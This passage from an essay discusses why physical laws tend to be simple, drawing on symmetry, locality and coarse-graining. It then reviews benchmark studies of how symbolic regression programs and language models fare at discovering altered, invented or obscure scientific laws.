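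Wilczek attributes the elegance of the real laws mainly to symmetry and locality. A law has a symmetry if some change makes no difference to it, as Wigner described for changes of place and time. Locality means that things directly affect only what is next to them, so physicists can work out a large system's behavior from simple interactions among its parts. Together, symmetry and locality restrict the laws to certain forms of differential equation. The equations stay symmetric and local under coarse-graining, which replaces fine detail with averages over larger regions or longer times. Wilczek thinks this is why physicists had beautiful equations long before they had a theory of elementary particles.

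### Particles hopping along a line

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies a model in which all three ideas are easy to see. Particles sit at sites along a line. At each time step, every particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites left or right.

Suppose 1,000 sites are joined in a ring, so that the line has no ends. If particles could hop from any site to any other, a full description would need a million probabilities for the first tick and another million for the next. Locality allows each particle only seven moves, which leaves 7,000 probabilities per tick. Symmetry in space makes the probabilities the same at every site, which leaves seven. Symmetry in time makes those seven the same at every tick.

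Coarse-graining reduces the seven to three. After many ticks, the density of particles ρ follows the diffusion equation to a good approximation:

∂ρ/∂t = D ∂²ρ/∂x² − v ∂ρ/∂x + Rρ

Here R is the rate at which particles appear or vanish, v is their average drift, and D is the diffusion constant, which measures how fast they spread out. If no particles appear or vanish and hops to the left and right are equally likely, R and v are both zero and only D remains.

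For example, suppose all seven moves have the same probability. The average squared length of a hop is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/7 = 4, and D is half of that. Under a different rule, particles never hop two sites, and the other five moves each have a probability of one fifth. The average squared length is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5, which is also 4. After one tick it's easy to tell the two rules apart, because only the first puts particles two sites from where they started. After 100 ticks, both produce a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 sites, and their densities at the centre differ by less than one part in 2,000.

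Machta and colleagues calculated how much data it takes to measure each combination of the seven probabilities. After one tick, all the combinations are equally easy to measure. After many ticks, R, v and D are the easiest, in that order, and finer features of the curve's shape take more and more data. Similarly, someone watching particles diffuse through water could not work out the angle between the bonds in a water molecule, and would not need it to predict the diffusion.

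The researchers found the same pattern in a 13-parameter model of a magnet at its critical temperature, where the magnetism disappears. As they looked at fewer and fewer of its atoms, only two combinations of parameters stayed easy to measure: the strength of the applied field and the difference from the critical temperature. The same model describes liquids near the point where they become indistinguishable from their vapour, although the microscopic details are quite different.

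The diffusion equation is therefore simple even if the rule for the hops isn't. This is good evidence that many large-scale laws are simple, whether or not anyone has discovered them, as long as the microscopic parts of the systems they describe interact locally and in the same way everywhere.

### Counting interactions

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, similarly counts the couplings in physical theories in general. Couplings are the numbers that set how strongly a theory's parts interact. If every group of parts could have its own interaction, a system with N parts would have about 2ᴺ couplings. The table applies his formulas to 1,000 spins, which are tiny magnets that point either up or down, in a 10 × 10 × 10 cube, without correcting for the spins at the surface having fewer neighbours.

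| Restriction | Couplings | For 1,000 spins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2ᴺ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| At most four spins interact at once | about N⁴/24 | about 42 billion |
| Only neighbours interact | 3N | 3,000 |
| All neighbours interact equally | 1 | 1 |

Without any restrictions, measuring the couplings would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform on the system, leaving nothing to predict. If all the restrictions hold, one measurement is enough to predict the rest. The theory of light and electrons comes close to this, since its only parameters are the electron's mass and a number, about 1/137, that sets the strength of the interaction.

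The interactions also tend to have simple forms. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) notes that in most of physics the Hamiltonian, the formula for a system's energy, is a polynomial of degree two to four, so no term multiplies more than four quantities together. The degree is four in the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. Symmetry, locality and this low degree reduce the Standard Model to 32 parameters.

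Lin and colleagues give several reasons for the low degree, and they don't all support the idea that nature is simple. One is that low powers approximate almost any smooth formula when a system is only slightly disturbed. For example, a pendulum's potential energy is proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle of swing in radians. The simpler θ²/2 is too large by only about 0.3% at 11 degrees, but by 23% at 90 degrees. Some Hamiltonians may therefore have a low degree because physicists chose to study small disturbances, which is a selection effect. Another reason is that higher-order terms tend to become negligible for anyone who observes only large-scale quantities, and this doesn't depend on which disturbances physicists study.

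A theory with 32 parameters is simple compared with one that has 10³⁰¹, but not compared with Kepler's third law. Symmetry and locality limit how many constants a theory needs, but not necessarily the length of the formulas that follow from it. They also apply most directly to differential equations, which Constantin and colleagues left out of their count. A short, local and symmetric differential equation can have a very long solution, or none that anyone can write as a formula.

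Simplicity also depends on which variables people observe. Lin and colleagues warn that discarding some of the variables in a simple system usually complicates the relation between the remaining ones. Suppose that spins on a square grid interact only with their neighbours, and that one spin is invisible. Its four neighbours don't interact directly with each other, but they will seem to, in six pairs and one group of four, so seven apparent couplings replace four real ones. Averaging over blocks of neighbouring spins complicates the relation much less, because the blocks still interact almost entirely with neighbouring blocks. A law that is short in variables nobody has thought of could therefore be long in the accessible ones, and a program given only a table of accessible variables would have to find the long version.

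### Neighbouring layers

*Nature Conformable to Herself* (Gell-Mann, 1992) compares fundamental physics to an onion. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the mathematics that describes one layer suggests the mathematics of the next. Gell-Mann had worked on several of these layers and was one of the physicists who proposed quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons.

His title comes from Isaac Newton, who wrote that nature is "very consonant and conformable to her self". Newton noted that gravity, magnetism and electricity act over distances large enough for anyone to notice, and suggested that other forces might act over distances too small for people to have observed. He was right, because the nuclear forces act over such distances. Newton expected unknown forces to resemble known ones, but he also recognized a selection effect, since he thought people knew the long-range forces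 because they were easy to notice. The resemblance is limited, because the strength of the nuclear forces does not follow the inverse-square law that gravity and electricity share.

Gell-Mann's main modern example starts with electromagnetism. Its equations keep the same form if an internal angle of the charged particles shifts by a different amount at each place, provided the electromagnetic field changes to compensate. In the 1950s, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills replaced this angle with a larger set of rotations whose order matters, as with turning a book around one axis and then another. Theories of this form, called non-abelian gauge theories, now describe the weak and strong nuclear forces.

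The resemblance could have a different cause. Gell-Mann reports the physicist Feza Gürsey's suggestion that the mathematical structures useful in physics are comparatively rare. If so, physicists may keep returning to similar structures partly because they have few to choose from.

Coarse-graining creates another difficulty. Gell-Mann says each layer depends on the one inside it only through a few parameters. A layer could therefore look simple even if the one beneath it were complicated, just as two different hopping rules produced the same bell curve. Wilczek says the Standard Model is "surely not the ultimate truth", so it may be a coarse-grained version of something else. Its simplicity is good evidence about other theories at similar scales, but weaker evidence about a much deeper one.

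### Simplicity as a starting assumption

Chen (2023), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, argues that simplicity is a basic guide to which propositions are laws. Other things being equal, a simpler candidate is more likely to be a law. To see why he thinks people need this principle, suppose that F = ma holds until some future moment, after which force follows this rule:

F = (8m⁹ − m⁵/7 + πm³ + km² + m)a

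This combined law fits every observation so far as well as F = ma does, but nobody takes it seriously. Chen concludes that people who expect the future to follow known laws are already assuming that laws are reasonably simple. He thinks that nothing more basic justifies this assumption and that science could not proceed without it.

The principle concerns which propositions are laws, rather than which are true. Consider Einstein's equation for gravity and a rival that allows every spacetime the equation allows, plus a few random ones that violate it. The rival is more complicated, but it must be true whenever Einstein's equation is, so it can't be less likely to be true, though it can be less likely to be a law.

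This principle gives a reason to expect simple laws even if the known ones aren't typical. But it only compares candidates that are otherwise equally good, so it doesn't limit how long a law can be. Physicists accepted Planck's radiation formula over Wien's shorter one because Planck's fitted the measurements better. If every formula that fits a phenomenon is long, the simplest of them will be long too. Chen also says that the principle is fallible and that the true laws may be less simple than the accepted ones. He is writing about fundamental laws, so the principle offers less guidance about the laws of, say, living tissue.

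Chen also points out that simple laws need not be symmetric. He imagines a two-dimensional world in which matter fills the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed fractal. A point c belongs to the set if the results stay within bounds when you start with zero and repeatedly square the number and add c. For c = −1 the results alternate between −1 and 0, so −1 is in the set. For c = 1 they run 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 is not. The law of this world fits on one line, though the pattern of matter it produces is far more complicated. The law has no symmetry in space or time that would help anyone find it, so physicists who looked only for symmetric laws could miss it.

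### Does the evidence come from the same sample?

Physicists believe in symmetry and locality because the laws they have found are symmetric and local. If selection biased that sample, the belief may be biased too.

Roberts acknowledges part of the problem. Experimenters are small parts of the universe and can perform only local experiments, so unsurprisingly their theories predict the results of local experiments. Most other conceivable experiments would compare a large fraction of a system's parts across vast regions, or take too long for anyone inside the system to complete. Nobody would have found any laws that appear only in such comparisons.

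He also suggests, more speculatively, that observers could not exist without sparse interactions, which involve only a few parts at a time. If every part interacted with every other, any disturbance would affect the whole system at once, and nothing would be stable enough to measure. If he is right, any universe with observers would have mostly sparse fundamental laws. There would still be a selection effect, but it would determine which universes are observed, and the undiscovered fundamental laws of our universe would be mostly sparse too.

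Wilczek argues that mathematics describes nature well because nature obeys mathematical principles. He imagines an "Alert Reader" objecting that this is circular, since physicists inferred those principles from the success of mathematics. Wilczek replies that a circular argument can be "an ascending helix". The laws that Archimedes, Kepler and Galileo discovered each seemed like a separate miracle at the time. Physicists can now derive them from a deeper theory centered on symmetry and locality, so they know more than they did when they started.

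This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because a theory that unites separately discovered laws does explain something. It is a weaker answer to the charge of selection, because the laws of Archimedes, Kepler and Galileo are all in the sample, and connections among them don't show that undiscovered laws have the same features.

Predictions made before anyone had looked are better evidence. Wilczek points out that non-abelian gauge theories became a striking success for symmetry about a decade after Wigner's 1960 essay on the effectiveness of mathematics. In 2006 Wilczek also listed four discoveries he expected symmetry to lead to. One was the Higgs particle, which the Large Hadron Collider found in 2012. The others were supersymmetric partners of the known particles, proton decay, and light particles called axions, and searches have so far found none of them.

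The three failures are not conclusive. Protons might decay too rarely, and axions might interact too weakly, for anyone to have detected either. The missing supersymmetric particles are more of a problem, because Wilczek's argument for them required some to be light enough for the collider to produce. Physicists have wrongly relied on symmetry before. Most assumed that the laws of nature did not distinguish left from right, until an experiment in 1957 showed that the weak nuclear force does.

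### Which undiscovered laws would be simple?

Undiscovered fundamental laws are likely to resemble the known ones in form, at least at energies not far above those already reached. Extrapolating further is riskier. In 1992 Gell-Mann compared the energies of existing experiments, a few hundred times the mass of a proton, with the energies at which some theories unite the forces, several hundred billion times higher. He expected interesting physics in between, while others expected none. The Large Hadron Collider has since extended the explored range only about tenfold. Even if the laws at higher energies resemble the known ones, a program's success at rediscovering known laws would be a poor guide to whether it could discover these, because it would have no data from those energies to fit.

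The case is also strong for effective laws of systems that resemble familiar ones. A program that can recover the diffusion equation from data on spreading ink has a good chance with a new material in which something else hops at random, so rediscovery tests are probably fair here. However, the closer the resemblance, the less clear it is that the program has found a new law rather than the old one with a different diffusion constant.

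Turbulence is harder, even though the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids are compact, local and symmetric, the features Wilczek describes. The difficulty comes from averaging the equations to get a law for the large-scale flow. They contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is usually not the product of the averages. If the speed at some point is 1 for half the time and 3 for the other half, the square of the average speed is 4, but the average of the squared speed is 5. An equation for the average flow therefore contains a new unknown, the average of the squares. An equation for that unknown contains averages of three velocities multiplied together, and so on without end.

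Physicists call this the closure problem, because no small set of averages is enough to predict how those averages will change. In the hopping model, three numbers were enough because the hops were far smaller than the spreading cloud, but turbulence has eddies of every size from the smallest to the largest, with no such gap in scale. Laure Zanna's equation for ocean eddies is an attempt at an approximate closure, and the simplicity of the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't guarantee that a short equation will do this well.

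Living matter raises a similar problem, though the evidence is mixed. Machta and colleagues also examined a model of a chain of enzymes that carries signals inside a cell. As in the hopping model, its predictions depended mostly on a few combinations of parameters. Measuring the least important combinations would take at least ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important one. But the researchers say that many areas outside physics have no clear gap between the microscopic scale and the scale of the observations, so the systematic methods that simplify models in physics do not work there.

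*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression, which helps to explain why a few important combinations may not be enough for a short law. In parameter-space compression, a system's large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of its microscopic parameters. In state-space compression, a few coarse variables predict the system's future better than the detailed ones do. Diffusion has both, since seven probabilities reduce to three numbers and the positions of all the particles reduce to a density. The enzyme model clearly has parameter-space compression, but its many concentrations may not reduce to a few variables. A biologist might therefore be able to predict the cell's response without a short law for it.

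Some living systems do have short laws, such as the cell-division equation that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program found in Trepat's data. That equation belongs with the short relations that people haven't looked for. These are short by definition, so their simplicity needs no argument, but we can't infer from symmetry and locality how many there are.

The arguments for simplicity help least with regularities that have no short formula. Wilczek quotes Richard Feynman's remark that nobody can see whether Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, contains frogs. A protein's atoms obey that equation, which is local and symmetric, but no one has derived from it a short formula for the protein's folded shape.

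## How do machines do when the law is not in the textbooks?

Nobody could check a machine's answers on undiscovered laws, so researchers have tested machines on laws that are longer, less famous, altered or invented. Lower scores on these laws could have at least three causes. A language model may remember a textbook formula, which it cannot do with an invented one, the new law may be more complicated, or its form may be unlike those the machine tends to try. The first cause is a flaw in tests on known laws, while the other two make the law harder to find.

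### Old laws, long and short

Cranmer compiled nine laws that scientists first found by fitting data, and tested six symbolic regression programs on them, including his own, PySR. None of these programs was trained on textbooks, so they could not have succeeded by recalling the laws. Cranmer used data from original sources, such as Edwin Hubble's 1929 paper on the speeds of galaxies, where those data were easy to get. Otherwise he generated data from the formula and added noise. The programs had to find each law's form and constants, with five attempts per law and up to an hour per attempt.

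The lengths in the table follow the counting rules used earlier for textbook formulas, except that constants multiplied together count as one, because a program needs only their product.

| Law | Formula | Length | PySR, out of 5 | Other five programs, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble (speed and distance of galaxies) | v = kD | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Kepler's third law | P = k√(a³) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
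| Leavitt (brightness and period of pulsating stars) | M = k·log P + c | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ideal gas | P = knT/V | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Bode (planetary distances) | a = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Newton's gravitation | F = k·m₁m₂/r² | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Schechter (numbers of galaxies by luminosity) | n = k·Lᵅ·exp(cL) | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rydberg (wavelengths of light from hydrogen) | 1/λ = k(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
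| Planck (radiation from a hot body) | B = kν³/(exp(bν/T) − 1) | 13 | 0 | 0 |

PySR recovered the seven shortest laws every time and never recovered the two longest. This is consistent with longer laws being harder to find, but nine laws is a very small sample. The order also depends on how one counts symbols. The Schechter function has 15 symbols when written with separate constants, as astronomers write it, which is more than the Rydberg formula's 11.

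The other programs show no such pattern among the laws they recovered. They did best by far on the Schechter function, the longest of these laws, and worst on Hubble's law, the shortest. Cranmer explains that the data for Hubble's law, a straight line, were noisy and sometimes biased. Two of the programs still came close to the law every time, with an expression wrong only by a constant factor. Length is therefore only one influence on success, and data quality can matter more.

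One of the six programs, a neural network trained on billions of randomly generated formulas, recovered none of the nine laws. Cranmer suggests that such a network has trouble with real data and with cases unlike its training examples. He also warns that he was more likely to run his own program under stable conditions than programs he did not know, and some of the other programs' failures were crashes.

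### Remembering the answer

Language models have read the textbooks, so they may recall a law instead of discovering it from data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this could happen in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. They told each model which quantity to predict and gave it the names, units and typical ranges of the input variables, but no data, then asked for the standard formula. A model counted as recalling the formula if at least three of its five answers had the right form.

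Ten OpenAI models recalled 59% of the Feynman equations on average, and GPT-6 recalled 76%. GPT-6 could therefore pass most of a rediscovery test built on those equations without looking at the data. Some of this may come from reasoning as well as memory, because units alone can determine much of a formula, as they did for the entropy of a black hole. Either way, the score doesn't measure whether the model can find a law in data.

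Huang and colleagues therefore built a test, SciLaws-Bench, from 118 current research problems in six disciplines, including ecology, engineering and the social sciences. Each problem has real data and at least one published formula. The same ten models recalled only 28% of these formulas. In a wider group of fourteen models, there were 11 formulas that every model recalled and 46 that none did. The 11 include the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a substance, and the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the number of earthquakes to their size. The 46 that none recalled are also published laws, but much more obscure.

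To test whether models can discover a law they can't simply recall, the researchers had language models propose changes to each published formula. One change adds a term to a formula for the strength of earthquake shaking, so that the shaking also weakens as the rock absorbs energy. A simulator produces data from the altered formula, with noise modelled on the real data. The model under test starts with no data, chooses which measurements to request within a budget, and submits a formula. It gets half marks for recovering the published form, three-quarters for adding most of the new terms, and full marks for the complete altered law.

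GPT-6 earned an average mark of 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 earned 59%. These percentages are not the share of laws each model found. A model that recovered only the published form on every problem would average 50%, so Opus 5.5 did only slightly better. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the fourteen models, never did so.

On average, the models recovered the published form in 92% of attempts on the 11 famous formulas and 61% on the 46 obscure ones, but they recovered the complete altered law in 12% to 13% of attempts in both groups. Memory seems to have helped them recover the published form but not the alteration. Among attempts that recovered the published form, about a seventh also recovered the complete law when the formula was famous, compared with about a fifth when it was obscure.

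In the Beer–Lambert problem, an extreme case, all fourteen models recovered the published form and none found the complete altered law. Perhaps models stop searching once they recognise a famous formula. But the terms added to famous formulas may also happen to be harder to detect, because an added term can be a small part of the signal. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

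### More complicated laws

The altered laws in SciLaws-Bench stay close to known ones. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) instead generated whole systems at random, and their test does not supply a trial form of the solution. Each system is a small program, such as a set of differential equations, and may contain unmeasured quantities. In one system, two populations compete only through two hidden food supplies. Each population eats from one supply and depletes the other, and the agent (a language model that can carry out experiments) sees only the population sizes.

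The agent can do only a limited amount of experimenting. It can change the starting populations, hold one population fixed, or run the system for longer. It writes candidate programs in the same language that defines the systems, and a separate program fits the coefficients. The final program must predict the results of experiments the agent never saw, including some with more extreme conditions and much longer runs. For most systems, it passes if its error is below a tenth of the system's variation, even on the hardest group of experiments.

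GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. Memory cannot explain much of these results, because a private random seed determines each system and the generator rejects any that match one of 300 named laws.

The systems vary in complexity, so the results can show whether success falls as complexity rises. The language includes response functions such as exponentials, logarithms and saturating curves, which level off as the input grows. The table groups the 80 systems by how many of these functions the true program uses.

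| Response functions in the true program | Systems | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 28 | 21 (75%) | 19 (68%) |
| Two | 21 | 14 (67%) | 8 (38%) |
| Three or more | 31 | 13 (42%) | 11 (35%) |

Both models did worse as the number rose, which fits the idea that complicated laws are harder for machines. But the groups also differ in the types of system they contain. The 28 systems in the top row come from only seven of the test's 20 types, and some types are much harder than others. The nine models solved systems of chemicals that react and spread in 34 of 36 attempts, but solved chemical reactions in a vessel in only one of 36.

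The agents also did worse when some quantities were hidden. Among deterministic systems that change over time, excluding those that represent networks, they solved 71% of attempts when everything was measurable and 23% when something was hidden. The hidden quantities seem to explain only part of this gap. Ji and colleagues gave four of the models 18 of the systems with hidden quantities again, with every hidden quantity now recorded and nothing else changed. The models solved 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 before. The same four models had solved 45 of 60 attempts at systems that had nothing hidden in the first place.

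Recording the hidden quantities raised the success rate from 11% to 24%, which closed about a fifth of the gap with the 75% rate for systems that never had any. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the two groups. The most obvious candidate is that the equations of systems with hidden quantities are harder to work out even when all the variables are known.

The network systems, which have 5, 12 or 32 connected nodes, all of them measured, support this. GPT-6 Astra solved 8 of the 12 networks, while the other eight models together solved only 4 in 96 attempts. In one 12-node network, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both correctly identified all sixteen connections. GPT-6 Astra modelled the nodes' influences on each other as saturating and passed narrowly, while DeepSeek modelled them all as proportional and failed badly. Larger networks were not consistently harder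 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved two of the four 5-node networks, all four 12-node networks and two of the four 32-node networks.

Lack of data was rarely the obstacle. Ji and colleagues fitted the true program's coefficients to data from the experiments that the agents had run in their 490 failed attempts. In 268 cases, the fitted program passed the hidden tests. In another 180, it passed only if the fitting started from the true coefficients, so the data contained the answer but the fitting routine could miss it. In the other 42, the data did not determine the system. The researchers had already checked that all these systems were solvable within the experiment budget, but systems in nature may not be.

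Older methods did about as well as language models on systems that do not change over time, but much worse on systems that do. Ji and colleagues ran nine older methods, including Cranmer's program and several neural networks, on the 64 deterministic systems. On the 16 that do not change over time, these methods together solved 10, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9 each. On the 48 that do, the older methods solved 4, GPT-6 Astra 30 and Claude 22. A test that asks for the rediscovery of a law from a table of measured quantities, such as the planets' distances and periods, is much more like the first group than the second.

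### Unfamiliar forms

A law can be short and still have a form nobody would think to try. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) designed the 22 simulated worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* with this in mind. In some, gravity falls off with distance in an unusual way. Others have several kinds of particle, a force that periodically reverses direction, invisible particles or an extra dimension. The agent can run experiments over several rounds, placing test particles and seeing where they go. It then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. The agent passes if the program's normalised error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric the researchers wrote.

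Claude Opus 4.7 did best among eleven models, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% in at least one of five. No other model passed more than 9%, even with five attempts. Both leading models are older than the models in the other two tests, so the best current models would probably score higher.

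GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gave worse explanations than Opus 4.7, and its explanations and pass rate improved little when it had more than four rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its constants. The leading models struggled most in worlds with something hidden, such as a third kind of particle or an extra dimension. In one failure, the agent took measurements at too few points in time to notice that the force was changing.

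This design makes memory of little use, but it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity. It lacks a comparison set of equally complex worlds with ordinary physics, so a model might do just as badly on a textbook system with a hidden particle.

Other tests stay closer to textbook physics. NewtonBench alters twelve well-known laws, for example by making gravity fall off as 1/r¹·⁵ instead of 1/r². Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models reached about 30% on its complex tasks and that a little noise halved performance. LLM-SRBench consists of rewritten known equations and synthetic ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as a standard test for their method in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*.

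The clearest evidence about familiarity comes from an experiment by Ji and colleagues. They generated pairs of systems that shared one mechanism, meaning one piece of an equation, but the mechanism applied to different variables in different equations. An agent investigated the first system, and a fresh copy then investigated the second, starting with either nothing, the first agent's final program, or the true program for the first system.

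Agents with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. On a control system that differed from the second only in that the shared mechanism had been replaced, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. Both groups faced the same second system, so its complexity cannot explain the difference. The program helped because it contained a form that the agent could reuse.

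Some agents had the correct program because they had solved the first system, so they may simply have been better. Comparing only the agents that were given the correct program with those that started with nothing avoids this problem, but shrinks the difference to 10 of 36 against 4 of 35. There were also only four sets of systems. The result tentatively suggests that undiscovered laws built from familiar mechanisms are easier for machines to find than those that need new ones.

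Agents usually failed because they could not find the right unfamiliar law, not because they insisted on a textbook one. In 449 of 717 attempts, the agent wrote at least one program that matched a named law, but it usually moved on to something else. Only 68 final programs matched a named law, and 49 of those failed, which is a tenth of all failures.

### Choosing a formula without the answer

Tests on known laws can also make a machine look better than it is, because the tester can recognize the right formula. Cranmer checked the program's lists of formulas by eye and counted an attempt as successful if the true formula appeared anywhere in the list. This is a fair way to compare search methods, but someone looking for an undiscovered law would not know which formula to keep.

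Language models often choose poorly among the formulas they have tried. For problems with real data, Huang and colleagues scored every candidate formula the models had tried, using data the models had not seen. Several weaker models had tried formulas about as good as those of the strongest models, but submitted worse ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's submission scored on average 0.14 below its best candidate, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

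GPT-5.4-mini gained less from extra attempts than it could have, because it often didn't choose the best one. When it made 20 attempts at each problem instead of 5, the best score among them rose by 4.5 points, but the score of the attempt it chose rose by less than 2. In 60% of the groups of five it chose from, another formula was at least as good as its choice on both accuracy and scientific validity, and better on one of them.

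Ji and colleagues found a similar problem. In 235 of the 510 attempts in which an agent submitted more than one program, the final program predicted worse than an earlier one. In one of these attempts, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model of two populations and cut the error on its own data by 76%. The revision removed a term that had kept one population from growing without limit. Removing the term made no difference in the conditions DeepSeek had sampled, but in the hidden experiments the predicted population exploded and the error rose from 0.29 to 126.

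Ji and colleagues recommend testing a candidate formula under conditions where it could fail, rather than those it was fitted to. The advice also applies to a real undiscovered law, if someone can run the extra experiments. Where they cannot, as in much of astronomy, a machine may be able to produce only a list of plausible formulas.

### Invented laws are not undiscovered laws

People chose how to generate the invented laws, so a machine's score on them depends on those choices. Two of Ji's generators produce a named law in about one draw in 20,000, before any filtering. This figure describes only the generators, so it doesn't show that textbook laws are a tiny fraction of all laws. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, among the first an ecologist learns, come up about once in 22 million draws from one generator. Other generators in the same test, whose formulas relate quantities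 without any change over time, produce a named law in about one draw in 250, because they produce short formulas more often.

The filters make the sample even less like the laws in textbooks. In most types of system, the generator rejects any candidate whose equations are all linear, and any whose structure took fewer than 48 bits of random choices to specify, equivalent to 48 coin tosses. A relation as short as Ohm's law could hardly get through. If many undiscovered laws are short relations that nobody has looked for, scores on these systems understate how well machines would do with them.

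Other design choices make the test easier than discovering laws in nature. Every system can be written in the language the agent uses, and the researchers kept only systems that a good investigator could solve within the budget. The agent also receives a list of measurable signals, even if some are useless. The test could not include a law that depends on a quantity nobody has thought of, as was once true of electric current.

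SciLaws-Bench and DiscoverPhysics have their own selection biases. Language models proposed the altered formulas in SciLaws-Bench, and another judge selected them partly for simplicity and plausibility, so the benchmark is unlikely to include a law that no language model would think of. Wiemann and colleagues describe the worlds in DiscoverPhysics as curated rather than genuinely novel. The three tests also mostly score formulas and programs, so they leave out machines that predict well without producing either.

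Tests on invented laws also cannot measure the covariance of s and d that determines the effect of selection. People have never looked for these laws, so there is no record of how hard they are for people to discover. The tests can show only how a machine's success rate changes with features such as complexity.

The other half of Huang and colleagues' test uses real data, which come closer to the problem of discovering new laws. Models receive the measurements behind each of the 118 problems and try to find a formula that predicts unseen data better than any published one. Such a formula may be an undiscovered law. A model scores 50% for matching the best published formula and 100% for perfect prediction. GPT-6 averaged 51%, GPT-5.5 averaged 50%, and the other twelve models averaged less than 50%.

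The models beat the published formula more often when they could not recall it. In the table, a model's formula is better if its error was more than 4% lower than the published formula's, and a match if its error was within 4% of the published formula's.

| Result on unseen data | All models, 11 famous formulas | All models, 46 obscure formulas | GPT-6, famous | GPT-6, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
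| Better than the published formula | 12% | 36% | 36% | 59% |
| About the same | 49% | 16% | 45% | 17% |
| Worse, or no usable formula | 39% | 48% | 19% | 24% |

The first row doesn't show that machines do best away from the textbooks, because a model that recalls a famous formula can submit it and tie, which moves many results into the second row. When the two rows are added together, models at least equalled the published formula on 52% of the obscure problems and 61% of the famous ones. For GPT-6 the shares are 76% and 81%. Famous formulas may also be harder to improve because more people have tried, which would leave more room for improvement in the obscure problems without making those laws easier to find.

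In one of the obscure problems, GPT-5.5 found a formula for the efficiency of chillers, the machines that cool large buildings, that had about 62% less error than the published one. That could be a useful discovery, but accuracy alone does not make it a law. Huang and colleagues also checked whether each formula satisfied the scientific constraints in the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more scientifically valid in 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. In one nuclear physics problem, the best-fitting formula contained a resonance, a peak at a particular energy, that does not exist.

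## Could machines find easy what people find hard?

Nearly all the machines tested so far had to return a formula or a short program, which is also how people state laws. Step 3 of the selection argument, that what is hard for people is hard for machines, may hold mainly for machines of that kind. The best evidence against step 3 comes from neural networks trained only to predict.

### Predicting without a formula

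Protein folding was on Wilczek's 2006 list of important phenomena that mathematics had not mastered. In 2020 the neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and in 2024 two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Some of the information it uses comes from evolution. If two building blocks touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the sequences of related proteins in different species contain faint hints about which parts are in contact. A protein with 300 building blocks has 44,850 pairs to check, often across thousands of related sequences. Nobody could do this by hand, but it is a modest amount of data for a computer, so this kind of regularity should be hard for people to find and easy for machines.

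However, AlphaFold 2 did not solve the problem on Wilczek's list. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, point out that folding is a process, and that AlphaFold predicts only the final shape. They think treating neurological diseases will require knowing the whole path from the unfolded chain to that shape. AlphaFold succeeded on a related problem, which was also hard for people and also has no known short formula.

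Weather forecasting is different because physicists already know the main laws. Standard forecasts come from solving the equations for air, heat and moisture on a grid. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also began issuing forecasts from a neural network that learned from decades of past weather and doesn't solve those equations. The Centre reported that it was more accurate than the physics-based model on many measures. The network improves predictions people could already make, so it is weaker evidence than AlphaFold about whether machines can discover laws.

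Hansen and Succi suggest why networks can succeed on such problems. Four variables with a thousand possible values each have 10¹² combinations, about as many as the largest supercomputers can handle, and many problems have thousands or millions of variables. But most combinations never occur in nature. Those that do lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and training a network is an efficient way to find that surface. Hansen and Succi estimate that the largest language models, with nearly a trillion adjustable numbers, find surfaces with about 40 dimensions.

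If they are right, machines are good at finding regularities that involve many measured variables but few underlying ones. These regularities would be low-dimensional, like the known laws, but in underlying variables that nobody has named.

### Variables without names

In Lipson's video experiments, a program looked for such variables (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*). Physicists describe a double pendulum with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The program estimated the number at 4.7 (Columbia Engineering, 2022).

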